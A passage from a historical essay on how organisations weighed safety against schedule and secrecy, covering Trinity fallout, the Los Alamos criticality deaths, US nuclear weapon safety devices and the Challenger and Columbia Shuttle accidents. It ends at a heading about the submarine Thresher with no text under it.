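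The CDC history finds that measured and projected exposures passed the limits, but that officials moved nobody because of pressure to maintain secrecy and avoid legal claims. This is clearly true of the canyon. At the houses, the estimates stayed below 75 R, so officials could claim to have followed their rule. They had failed earlier, by setting the limit so high and overlooking people on the map. Poor communications made the problem worse, since some monitors drove out of radio range and could not report their findings. Warren wrote privately to Nolan about "a narrow escape", adding that a steady wind would have caused high mortality.

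A warning would have taken less effort than an evacuation, but Groves ruled it out before the test because he thought the danger would be modest in the right weather and feared drawing attention. The second reason disappeared when Hiroshima made the bomb public, yet doctors and intelligence agents visited the Ratliffs at least seven times over two years, on various pretexts, without telling them why. The family drank rainwater collected from the roof, and it had rained the night after the test. Investigators found no record that anyone took steps to reduce the exposure of the ranchers who stayed. Decades later, Hempelmann said that a few people had probably received too much radiation, but that he and his colleagues could not prove it and "just assumed we got away with it."

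#### What later studies found

Researchers at the National Cancer Institute have since reconstructed the doses, this time including contaminated air, food and water. According to the National Security Archive's summary, they estimate that fallout could account for 9.7% of thyroid cancers among people living in New Mexico in 1945, but only 0.3% of all their cancers. Five counties account for more than 70% of the projected excess. These figures come from a model of doses and risks because no one tracked the people exposed.

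Statewide death rates are harder to interpret. *Fallout from the Trinity nuclear test* gives New Mexico's infant mortality rate as 100.8 per 1,000 births in 1945, compared with 89.1 in 1944 and 78.2 in 1946. But more than half of 1945 had passed before the test, and a statewide rate doesn't show how many deaths were due to fallout rather than disease or poverty.

Another reconstruction found that 28 of New Mexico's 33 counties received more fallout than some counties elsewhere whose residents could already claim federal compensation. Congress created the compensation program in 1990 but left out the people living downwind of Trinity. It extended the program to New Mexico in July 2025, 80 years after the explosion.

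### Two deaths at Los Alamos

Plutonium becomes *critical* when it sustains a chain reaction. Surrounding it with material that reflects neutrons back into it brings it closer to that point. Los Alamos physicists measured how close it was by adding the material by hand, a little at a time.

On 21 August 1945, six days after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium core with only a security guard present. He dropped a brick onto the stack, the core went critical, and he died of radiation sickness 25 days later. The laboratory responded by forbidding anyone to do hazardous experiments alone.

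On 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin offered to do a critical assembly on the spot for a colleague who had asked to see one and would be taking over some of his work. He used a core that was there for checks before that summer's bomb tests in the Pacific. Seven other people were in or near the room. Raemer Schreiber, who was working across the room, joked that he would leave if Slotin meant to do it in two minutes. Slotin lowered a beryllium shell over the core, using a screwdriver to keep it from closing. The screwdriver slipped, and there was a blue flash. Slotin knocked the shell away, which stopped the reaction and probably saved the others, but he died nine days later.

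Los Alamos experimenters could already run criticality experiments from a distance in 1945. *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) describes experiments in which a piece of uranium dropped through a ring of uranium compound, making the assembly critical for an instant. The experimenters released the piece by pulling a cord from behind a wall of concrete blocks. Two of the drops produced far larger bursts of radiation than intended, but the estimated exposures stayed below 25 rep, a unit close to the roentgen. The equipment was crude and still needed handling between drops, but it kept people at a distance when the uranium went critical.

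Malenfant finds management negligent over the uranium drops and again over Daghlian's accident, for failing to see the need for effective safety controls. He writes that by the time of Slotin's accident, familiarity had apparently bred contempt for the danger. He was applying the standards of 1996, in the format of a modern incident report. A week after Slotin's accident, Schreiber wrote that he did not think Slotin criminally negligent, because the people watching had accepted the procedure by saying nothing. Their silence may excuse Slotin, but it does little to excuse the laboratory's managers, who already knew from Daghlian's death that such an experiment could kill.

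After Slotin's accident, the deputy director stopped all hand assembly until a remote-control laboratory was ready. The laboratory opened in 1947, and according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Dragon Bites Twice*, its operators worked about a quarter of a mile from the material. *Lest We Forget*, a letter to the Los Alamos Daily Post, reports 25 years without a disabling injury at the laboratory, although assemblies sometimes went critical by accident. *A Study of the Accidental Radiation Burst* analyses one such case, in February 1951.

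### How much the war explains

The war made the Trinity test less safe by tying it to a diplomatic meeting and giving Groves a strong reason for secrecy. Otherwise, the test team could have waited for better weather and warned the ranchers. Yet the war was just as urgent when Du Pont delayed its shield blocks and when Parsons chose to load the charge in the air.

Each of those precautions protected the project or people working on it, whereas a warning would have protected the ranchers downwind. Spare fuel channels secured the project's plutonium, in-flight loading protected its airbase and crew, and the ignition study protected everyone, including the people who commissioned it. The ranchers had no part in the decision and no way to discover what had happened to them. Keeping them ignorant also protected the Army from lawsuits, and the visits to the Ratliffs show that this motive outlasted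 the war.

The deaths at Los Alamos fit this explanation less well. Hand assembly endangered the physicists who did it, so they had good reason to want a safer method. But they had done it many times without harm, and Slotin's demonstration took only a few minutes to set up, whereas remote control needed a new building. He was under no pressure from the war or a deadline to do it that afternoon.

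The war may explain why hand assembly continued in the first weeks of peace, because the laboratory had formed its habits in wartime and was still supplying weapons and preparing for tests. It is a weaker explanation for the nine months between the two accidents. The laboratory could have ended hand assembly in August 1945, because the order it eventually gave did not depend on the remote-control building being ready.

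## Safety devices in American nuclear weapons, 1960 to today

Captain Parsons protected the airbase on Tinian by leaving the Hiroshima bomb incomplete until it was in the air. In the early 1950s, American crews applied the same principle by keeping the nuclear material out of their bombs until shortly before use. Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, counts five accidents in 1950 and more than 30 accidents and incidents over the next ten years, but none of these early ones risked a nuclear explosion.

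In the late 1950s designers began sealing the nuclear material inside the weapon at the factory. Sealed weapons were quicker to use and safer for the people handling them, but only switches kept an electrical fault from causing a nuclear explosion. Many of the switches turned on when 28 volts reached a small motor, and a broken wire in a crashing aircraft could supply that voltage. Others responded to the acceleration or air pressure of a real bombing run, which an accidental fall can also produce.

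### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two hydrogen bombs fell out. One hit the ground without a parachute and broke apart. The other landed by parachute almost undamaged, but the break-up and fall had triggered or damaged three of its four safety mechanisms. Parker Jones, an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, later wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. He added that crews had sometimes flown with that switch on, because of shorted wires or human error.

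Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the bomb respond better to such an accident. According to Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, the modification was then being introduced as a kit for the Air Force to install. The Air Force took that type of bomb off deployment until it had installed the kits. Stevens, who led much of Sandia's safety work, knew of no procedure for checking that the armed services installed such changes on time.

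In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker near Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its four bombs detonated on impact and scattered plutonium, and American crews removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. Two years later another B-52 crashed on the ice near Thule, Greenland, and the conventional explosives in all four of its bombs detonated. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion.

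The day after the Thule crash, the United States ended the programme that kept armed bombers in the air around the clock. From then until 1990, no American weapon accident scattered plutonium, according to *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a review of the arsenal by three physicists for the House Armed Services Committee. Ending the flights required no new device. The country also gave up less than it would have a few years earlier, because long-range missiles had taken over the most urgent targets and the government had already cut the flights after Palomares.

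### The limits of 1968

In March 1968 Carl Walske, the Defense Department official who dealt with the weapon laboratories, set numerical limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion:

- In normal storage and operation, no more than one in a billion for each weapon over its lifetime.
- In an accident, no more than one in a million for each weapon exposed to it.
- If the conventional explosive detonates at any single point, no more than one in a million of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT.

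Earlier requirements had allowed one chance in a million of an accidental explosion without stating whether that meant per weapon, per year or per accident. Stevens explains that this troubled Walske because, if the limit was per weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 weapons carried about one chance in 100 of an accidental explosion. At one in a billion, the same stockpile carries one chance in 100,000. The accident limit assumes that the accident has already happened, so designers could not meet it by arguing that aircraft rarely crash.

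The requirements for new weapons included Walske's limits, but thousands of older weapons remained unchanged. Some officials ignored the limits even for new systems. In the early 1970s, when Sandia engineers raised doubts about the Army's Safeguard missile defence system, the chairman of an Army safety committee replied that his committee used only qualitative standards. Walske, who was present, ordered a numerical assessment, which showed that a single electrical fault could set off the launch circuits of one of the system's missiles. Engineers corrected the design before deployment.

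### Strong links, weak links and the exclusion region

From 1968 to 1972 Sandia engineers burned and crushed weapon parts to learn how they behaved in accidents. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, wires from opposite sides of a warhead touched, and impacts forced switches closed. Nobody could predict every such failure, so the engineers designed a system whose safety did not depend on knowing exactly what an accident had done. They called this system, which works in three steps, *enhanced nuclear detonation safety*.

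1. A metal barrier surrounds the detonators and the circuits that fire them. The space inside is the *exclusion region*, and the barrier keeps stray electricity out of it.
2. Arming power can enter only through two *strong links*, switches that stay open unless they receive a particular signal. One needs a complex coded pattern that the crew sends when it deliberately arms the weapon. The other needs the motion of the weapon's proper flight. If a strong link receives the wrong pattern, it locks permanently in the safe position.
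3. A part that the weapon needs in order to fire serves as a *weak link*. It might be a capacitor that stops working for good at a lower temperature than the one that would destroy the barrier or the strong links. In a fire, the weapon therefore becomes a dud before its protection fails.

Tests and analysis gave the engineers confidence that a single strong link would fail to block stray power less than once in 1,000 accidents. If two links fail independently, both would fail less than once in a million accidents, which is Walske's limit. But if 1% of the accidents that defeat one link also defeat the other, both could fail as often as once in 100,000 accidents, ten times the limit. The two links respond to different signals to make such shared failures less likely.

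### Safer explosives, tougher cores and coded locks

Strong and weak links prevent unintended arming, but they cannot stop a crash from setting off a warhead's high explosive and scattering plutonium, as happened at Palomares and Thule. *Insensitive high explosive* makes that much less likely. *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990) puts the impact speed needed to detonate it at 1,200 to 1,300 miles an hour, compared with about 100 for conventional high explosive. But it has about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs about 50 percent more of it by weight.

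A *fire-resistant pit* is a plutonium core built to contain the plutonium even if it melts. It can survive an aircraft fuel fire of about 1,000°C for several hours. Burning missile propellant is hotter and may destroy it. A detonation of the surrounding explosive would also destroy it, so the pit is most useful in a weapon that also has insensitive explosive. Preventing a detonation matters more than containing a fire. Drell and his colleagues estimated that a detonation could contaminate about 100 square kilometres and a fire about one.

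A *permissive action link* is a coded lock that stops people from arming a weapon without authority. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in NATO in June 1962. Their purpose can conflict with that of the strong links, because commanders want to unlock a weapon as soon as they have permission to use it, whereas safety engineers want the arming switches to stay open until the weapon is on its way to the target. Sandia therefore kept the coded locks and the strong links in separate hardware.

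Stevens remembers the military being hostile to Walske over the coded locks. The Navy's submarine missiles had no equivalent, and as late as 1990 a crew could physically launch them without receiving a code from outside. The Air Force's Minuteman missiles had a launch code, but Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that commanders had for years set it to eight zeros so that it could not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code. Blair's account rests mainly on his own recollection, so it is uncertain evidence that commanders bypassed a lock they had been told to install.

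A similar bypass on the B61-5 bomb is better documented. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Nuclear Weapons* (2015), the B61-5 became the first weapon with the full detonation safety system in 1977. Some of the bombs stood on alert under ageing F-4 aircraft, which could not send the coded pattern that operated one of the bomb's two strong links in flight. Stevens wanted the ground crew to send the pattern as late as possible, when they entered the code for the permissive action link. Instead, the Air Force used a switch on the bomb's case to bypass that strong link at loading, so these new bombs stood on alert in peacetime with one of their two strong links bypassed.

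### Robert Peurifoy's campaign

By 1977, the argument over the older bombs had lasted more than three years. Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973, reviewed the weapons in service and concluded that those carried by aircraft were a high risk. He proposed a retrofit, which meant adding new devices to the existing weapons.

His first opponents were at his own laboratory, Sandia. When his team briefed its top managers in February 1974, some were indifferent and two vice presidents objected. They argued that a retrofit would suggest Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research.

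Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, supported him. In November 1974 Fowler wrote to the general in charge of weapon programmes at the civilian agency that built the weapons. He recommended retiring or refitting seven types of weapon and replacing four others by 1985. Until then, he wrote, the government should tell the Secretary of Defense about the risk and keep such weapons on alert only where national security absolutely required it. According to Stevens, officials mostly delayed, asking for a detailed safety study of each weapon.

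Peurifoy's colleague Stan Spray began showing visitors scorched circuit boards and other damaged parts, and by 1990 about 5,000 people had attended these briefings. The briefings had some effect on new weapons, but older weapons changed far more slowly. Soon after an early briefing, a Defense Department official made insensitive explosive mandatory for the only new weapon then in development, and Peurifoy insisted on the new detonation safety system in every new design.

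| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1968 | Walske sets the numerical limits |
| 1972 | Sandia develops the new detonation safety system |
| 1974 | Fowler formally recommends refitting or replacing older weapons |
| 1977 | First weapon with the full system enters service |
| 1979 | First weapon with insensitive explosive enters service |
| 1984 | Modification of older weapons begins |
| 1990 | 52% of the stockpile has the detonation safety system and 25% has insensitive explosive |

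Refits were delayed partly because they competed with new weapons for the same budget, and the programme for improving the stockpile gave priority to new production. Refitting a weapon also seemed wasteful once a replacement was planned, even when the old weapon would remain in service for years.

Military officers also worried about reliability, because any switch that can block an accidental detonation can also block an intended one. If each strong link worked 999 times in 1,000, a pair of them would make about one weapon in 500 a dud. Commanders expected to notice those duds in a war, but they had never seen an accidental nuclear explosion. The Army had made the same argument against extra switches on missile warheads in the late 1950s.

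Responsibility for safety was also divided. The Energy Department and its predecessors designed and built the weapons, but the armed services held most of them and decided what they had to do in battle. The House Armed Services Committee's panel found that the service using a weapon chaired the groups that reviewed its safety, so many members were judging a system their own superiors wanted. Two of the three members of the senior council on nuclear weapons came from the Defense Department. The Energy Department's top weapons post had been vacant or held by an acting official for more than three years before October 1990.

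### Taking the SRAM-A off alert

In the 1980s Peurifoy worried most about the SRAM-A, a short-range nuclear missile carried by bombers that stood loaded beside runways. Its warhead had neither the new detonation safety system nor insensitive explosive. Crews regularly started the bombers' engines in readiness drills, and other aircraft took off and landed nearby. In September 1980 a B-52 caught fire on the ground at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind kept the flames away from its nuclear weapons.

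In February 1988 Peurifoy, by then a vice president, invited the senior council on nuclear weapons to a briefing and received no reply. The following month Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the matter with Joseph Salgado, the Under Secretary of Energy, who agreed it was serious but passed it to a subordinate. Later that year reviewers led by Gordon Moe, a former White House adviser, warned that attention to safety had waned. Welber then softened the draft of another letter, addressed it to a less senior official and signed it, but nobody answered.

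In April 1989 Senator John Glenn happened to visit Sandia while campaigning for a colleague. After hearing Peurifoy, Glenn asked whether the new Secretary of Energy, James Watkins, knew of the problem, and said he would see Watkins soon. Moe and Peurifoy later briefed Watkins and the Defense Secretary, Dick Cheney. In the spring of 1990 the directors of the weapon laboratories told Congress of their concerns, and on 25 May the *Washington Post* reported that the Defense Department had decided to leave the missile on alert. Cheney took it off alert on 8 June.

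The House Armed Services Committee had just appointed its panel of three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes. In December they recommended the new detonation safety system for every weapon, and insensitive explosive and fire-resistant pits for every weapon carried by aircraft. They saw no technical reason for delay. Their report came after Cheney's first order, so it does not explain that order, but it put the dispute on the public record under the names of three eminent scientists.

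Stevens credits the outcome to perseverance, knowledge of how the system worked, luck and a leak to the press. He was one of the campaigners and admits that his account is opinionated, but the dates in it support him on one point. Letters through official channels had failed for 16 years, and the decision came about a year after an outsider took the matter to the top. By then the Cold War was also ending, so taking a missile off alert meant giving up less, and new three-dimensional computer models had shown that some warheads were more likely to explode accidentally than anyone had thought. The Defense Department quickly modified some nuclear artillery shells once it knew of a serious problem with them, so officials could act fast when a danger was specific and the repair was small.

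### The W88 and the price of range

The W88, a warhead for the Navy's Trident II submarine missile, shows how a safety measure can reduce a weapon's performance. In 1983 its designers chose conventional explosive, although they could have used insensitive explosive. The warheads also sit in a ring around the missile's third-stage motor, whose propellant can detonate. If someone dropped a missile while loading it into a submarine, the motor might explode and drive fragments into the warheads. The panel's report described what the safer choices would have required.

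| Safer choice | What the Navy would give up |
|---|---|
| Insensitive explosive, same range and number of warheads | A modest part of each warhead's yield |
| Insensitive explosive, same yield and number of warheads | About 10% of maximum range |
| Insensitive explosive, same range and yield | One warhead in eight |
| Propellant that is very hard to detonate in the third stage | Less than 4% of maximum range |

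The Navy valued range because longer range gives submarines more ocean to hide in. On a flat map, if the range falls by 10%, the area from which a submarine can reach a given target shrinks by 19%. The officials who made the decision also judged that insensitive explosive would add almost no safety, because the Navy handled its missiles at isolated bases and then took them to sea. No submarine missile had been in an accident that scattered plutonium.

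Drell and his colleagues said that nobody had the data to judge how likely a loading accident was to detonate the motor and then the warheads, and they did not declare the W88 unsafe. They wanted the government to find out before building many more, and a plant shutdown that had interrupted production gave it time to do so. They also expected arms-control treaties to reduce the number of warheads on each missile. With fewer warheads, a missile could use both of the safer materials and still fly farther than the existing version. A simpler precaution was to mount the warheads after lowering the missile into its launch tube, so that an accident while loading the missile could not set them off.

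In September 1990 Ray Kidder, a physicist at the Livermore weapon laboratory, concluded in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons* that the Navy could replace the W88 with a safer warhead after no more than one or two extra nuclear tests. One option was to modify a warhead already in development for the SRAM-A's successor. He wrote that changing the missile's propellant would require missile tests but no nuclear tests. Kidder agreed that insensitive explosive would make the missile safer, but he thought the safety tests done by then suggested that the W88 met existing requirements without it.

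Von Hippel explains in *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB* that the number of tests mattered because warhead safety had become the laboratories' leading argument against a treaty banning all nuclear tests. The panel wanted research on designs that would keep the plutonium apart from the explosive until the weapon was armed. Kidder replied that these designs would require very many tests and might not be worth it. Von Hippel attributes the disagreement partly to politics, since Kidder considered a test ban important and the panel did not address a ban.

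The Navy kept the W88, and the United States later stopped nuclear testing, which limits how far designers can change a warhead. The government began producing a refurbished version in 2021, with new electronics and fresh conventional explosive. The W88 therefore remains in service in 2026 without insensitive explosive, 43 years after the original choice. Its planned successor, the W93, is not due until the 2030s.

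### Whether the upgrades were worth the money

Kidder called the nuclear safety record of American weapons perfect because no accident had produced a nuclear yield. Even at Goldsboro, one switch had held. One could conclude that the government was right to wait for replacements, and that later improvements add very little safety per dollar. At a 2012 workshop on American warheads, one participant said that safety "is not something I lose sleep over." Weaver reports that the government spent billions refurbishing the B61 bomb but shelved the more ambitious safety proposals because they would have cost too much and taken too long.

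A perfect record is weak evidence about very small risks. At the usual 95% confidence level, thirty accidents without a nuclear explosion would be compatible with a risk of nearly 10% in each. Confirming Walske's limit of one in a million in the same way would take about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion. The workshop expressed its confidence after most of the upgrades had been made, so its confidence does not show that the upgrades were unnecessary.

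Whether making an old weapon safer is worth the money depends on the chance that it would cause a nuclear explosion in an accident, which nobody could measure. Suppose a serious accident happens once in ten years, and a nuclear explosion would do a trillion dollars' worth of harm. If the weapon has a one in 1,000 chance of exploding in such an accident, making it safe is worth about $100 million a year. If the chance is one in 100,000, it is worth about $1 million a year. Sandia's burned circuit boards made the lower probability hard to defend, but they could not establish the higher one.

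The objection is much stronger against some upgrades than others. A warhead with separate components would have needed a long and expensive test programme, but the panel described the detonation safety system as relatively simple and inexpensive. Kidder himself wanted older weapons brought up to modern electrical standards, which required no nuclear tests. He also proposed that the military stop flying nuclear weapons in peacetime and keep armed bombers away from busy runways, neither of which would have required changes to the warheads.

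## The Space Shuttle and the US Navy's submarines after fatal accidents

The US Navy and NASA each started a safety programme after losing a crew, whereas officials could doubt that an American nuclear weapon would ever explode by accident. The submarine *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard, and the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off in January 1986, killing all seven. Both organisations then came under pressure to keep their craft in service. The Navy has never lost a submarine certified under its programme. NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, and its crew of seven in February 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compared the two organisations.

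### The joint in Challenger's boosters

Each of the Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was a stack of steel segments. The rim of one segment fitted into a groove in the next, and two rubber O-rings, the second a backup, sealed the gap. Putty in front of the rings was meant to keep hot gas away from them. When the motor lit, gas pressure was supposed to push the first ring tightly into the gap within a fraction of a second.

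A booster made in one piece would have had no such joints. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Rejected Seamless Rocket to Save Money* reported that NASA turned one down because of its price. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, found that NASA's selection board had ranked the winning company, Thiokol, last of four bidders on design, but had let its low costs override the other objections.

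In 1977 engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times its working pressure. Thiokol had calculated that the joints would close under pressure, but they opened by as much as 0.052 inches, enough that the second O-ring had nothing to press against. Leon Ray, an engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, said that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He wrote two further warnings, which his branch chief signed and sent in January 1978 and January 1979. The commission found no reply to either.

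The Shuttle began flying in 1981, and hot gas soon damaged the rings.

| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a first ring | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| December 1982 | The second ring might not seal once the joint opened | Waived the rule that required a backup, in March 1983 |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints on one flight | Accepted erosion up to a calculated limit |
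| January 1985 | Soot past first rings and heat on a second ring, after the coldest launch so far | Accepted the risk for the next flight |
| June 1985 | On an April flight, one first ring had never sealed and the second had eroded | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every flight |

In 1984, Thiokol calculated that O-ring erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory, so the margin was only about 5%. The ring that failed in April 1985 had lost 0.171 inches.

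One precaution made the damage more common. Technicians tested each joint for leaks by pumping air between the rings, but the putty could hide a faulty ring, so they raised the pressure from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure left holes in the putty that focused hot gas on the ring. Only one of the first nine flights, before the change, had damage in the joints that workers assembled at the launch site, compared with more than half of the flights afterwards. Thiokol and NASA knew of this side effect and kept the higher pressure because it made the leak test reliable.

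Under the 1985 constraint, no Shuttle was to fly until engineers had solved the problem or shown that it would not recur. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, imposed the constraint and waived it six times in a row. The officials above him who approved launches did not know it existed. In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. A Thiokol engineer proposed closing this one while his team was still looking for a solution. When Rogers asked him why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before *Challenger*'s launch, Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed.

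Engineers were developing a better joint, with an extra metal lip that held the two segments together so that pressure could not force them apart. According to a Rogers Commission hearing exhibit, its steel billets got an informal go-ahead in July 1985 and the drawings were released in October. The formal proposal reached Marshall on 20 January 1986, eight days before the launch, and the first parts were due in August. Waiting for the new joint from the time the steel was ordered would have grounded the Shuttle for more than a year.

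### Twenty-four flights a year

NASA had promised Congress and its customers a vehicle that would make space travel routine and cheap. One early plan called for a flight every week. By 1985 the goal was to reach 24 flights a year by 1990, but NASA flew only nine in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986. After the Challenger accident, the National Academies estimated that the three remaining Shuttles could sustain eight to ten flights a year.

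The Rogers Commission doubted that NASA could have flown the 15 flights. NASA's two simulators could train crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year. NASA had cut $83.3 million from a $285.3 million request for Shuttle logistics, and only 32,000 of the 50,000 spare parts it needed had arrived. Technicians took 45 parts from other Shuttles to get *Challenger* ready. Each $11.2 million in purchases postponed in 1986 would have cost $32.8 million over the next two years. Some contract workers at the launch site were working 72 hours a week or more.

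The pace also left less time to learn from each flight. NASA held *Challenger*'s main readiness review while the previous mission was still in orbit. Inspectors found more O-ring erosion in that mission's boosters, but they did not finish examining the boosters until four days after the review.

The commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch. NASA had set the schedule itself, although the government had encouraged it by making the Shuttle the main launcher for military and civilian payloads.

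### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986 forecasters expected 26°F at launch time the next morning. The O-rings on the coldest earlier flight had been at 53°F. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and Thiokol had measured the effect the year before by squeezing a ring between metal plates and then moving the plates apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. The ring had to seal in well under a second in a booster.

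That evening Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a conference call with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that the rule might keep NASA from flying until April.

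Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about 30. Two of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. A senior manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided among themselves to recommend launching, and Thiokol came back on the line to say so. Lund later testified that the company had always had to show Marshall it was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready".

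They could not prove it, partly because everyone on the call was comparing only the flights with damaged rings. One of those had launched at 75°F, so the cold seemed to make little difference. The commission later looked at all 24 flights. Three of the 20 with joints at 66°F or warmer had damage, as did all four at 63°F or colder. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would have been about one in 300.

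Neither Mulloy nor his superior told Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole Shuttle programme, about the dispute. Mulloy did call Aldrich at about 11:30 that night to warn him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes because of rough seas.

*Challenger* lifted off the next morning with its joints at about 31°F. Waiting for warmer weather would have delayed the launch far less than waiting for the new joint. After the accident, NASA spent 32 months redesigning the booster, and a White House advisory committee later put the cost of the recovery, including a replacement Shuttle, at $12 billion.

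### Did the managers know?

One explanation is that managers knew the joint was dangerous and flew anyway to keep the schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan proposed another, which she called the *normalization of deviance*. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes it as a process in which people gradually come to regard an anomaly as normal. When a ring comes back damaged but the crew returns safely, engineers conclude that this much damage is tolerable. They then judge the next flight by that standard, without anyone ever deciding to take a large risk.

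Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette. NASA's 24 safe flights before *Challenger* were weak evidence that the Shuttle was safe. Defense Daily's *Shuttle Columbia inquiry offers sobering grist for aviation safety at large* counts two fatal accidents in 113 flights, or about one in 57. At that level of risk, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is about 65%.

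If managers knew the danger, they would probably have sounded more worried in private than in public and hidden the damage from anyone who could ground the Shuttle. If they no longer recognized it, they would probably have recorded the damage openly, and the engineers closest to the joint would probably have shared their confidence for a time.

The documents up to early 1985 mostly support Vaughan's account. After the cold flight in January 1985, Thiokol recommended accepting the risk and called the condition "not desirable but acceptable". Even Boisjoly testified that he had thought flights in ordinary weather could continue, because tests showed that the rings sealed in the first moments after ignition. The NASA official who signed the 1983 waiver remembered the boosters as among the "least worrisome things" in the programme. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall gave NASA headquarters a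 full list of the erosion and advised that it was safe to keep flying, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had been hiding the problem.

Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for what happened in the following months. Boisjoly had warned Lund in writing on 31 July that a failure could kill people. Another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, came to believe that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint, though he admitted that he had not told the right people. The failure in April had also gone far beyond the limit on which managers based their confidence. Either explanation could account for Mulloy not raising the matter with Aldrich. He testified that he considered it settled at his own level, which the rules arguably allowed, but he had called Aldrich about the parachutes.

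In at least one decision, NASA clearly put schedule ahead of safety. It planned to use the Shuttle in May 1986 to carry two space probes into orbit, each attached to a rocket called Centaur, which used highly volatile fuel. A probe that missed its launch date would have to wait a year for the planets to line up again. Engineers had designed safety improvements for a later military version of Centaur, but NASA left them off the first two rockets because time was short. After the *Challenger* accident, it allotted more than $75 million to add them.

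According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission concluded that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The two possibilities call for different remedies. The threat of punishment may stop a manager who knows he is taking a risk, but it does little to deter one who believes he is following the rules. The second manager needs a standard that does not loosen after each lucky flight, enforced by someone with no launch date to meet. Schedule pressure matters in both cases, because a damaged ring is much easier to accept when the alternative is to stop flying.

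### Columbia

NASA redesigned the joint. The government also stopped using the Shuttle to launch commercial satellites, and NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* reports that several changes like this reduced the number of flights required. NASA created a headquarters safety office, but without the direct authority over safety that the Rogers Commission had recommended. Each space centre kept its own safety staff, who answered to the centre's director.

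The pressure returned in the 1990s with the International Space Station. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the Shuttle programme lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and NASA repeatedly took money from it to cover the station's cost overruns. NASA also set a date, 19 February 2004, for launching Node 2, a module that would complete the American core of the station. The board called this date an artificial requirement. *Investigators say NASA culture partly to blame for shuttle explosion* (Government Executive, 2003), which reported the board's findings, listed a rush to meet self-imposed deadlines among the causes.

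The Shuttle's large external tank held very cold fuel under a layer of insulating foam. NASA's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could hit the Shuttle, but foam came off on most flights and chipped the heat-resistant tiles, and repairing them became routine maintenance. In October 2002 an unusually large piece struck one of the boosters. Managers kept the Shuttle flying, and their deadline for explaining why the foam came off slipped to February 2003. *Columbia* took off before then, on 16 January. About 82 seconds later, a piece of foam weighing roughly 1.7 pounds hit the front edge of its left wing.

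AIChE's *Self evaluation tool*, a guide for chemical engineers, notes that engineers raised serious concerns within a day of the launch. They tried three times to get pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. Mission managers cancelled the one request that reached the military, partly because it had not come through the proper channel and nobody could point to a formal requirement for it. The engineers could not get the pictures without evidence of serious damage, which they needed the pictures to find. Thiokol's engineers had faced much the same demand for evidence in 1986. On 1 February hot gas entered the wing during the return to Earth and *Columbia* broke up. When investigators later fired foam at a wing panel, it made a hole about 16 inches across.

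The managers who refused to get pictures seem to have believed that foam could not do that much harm, because it never had. The refusal is hard to explain as a knowing gamble, because someone who expected the wing to fail would have wanted to look. Pictures would have taken little effort, and a later study found that another Shuttle might have been able to rescue the crew if NASA had discovered the damage early enough. Still, the managers were not completely confident. During the flight, the head of the mission management team wrote in an email that NASA's reasons for flying after the October strike had been poor, and she was also concerned about delays to later missions.

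The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report favoured the normalization explanation, but this is not independent support for Vaughan, because she largely wrote the chapter that argues for it. The report's other evidence does not depend on her theory. NASA had told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of trouble. The board found that this was not true in practice, and that the programme's safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis.

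### The Navy after the Thresher

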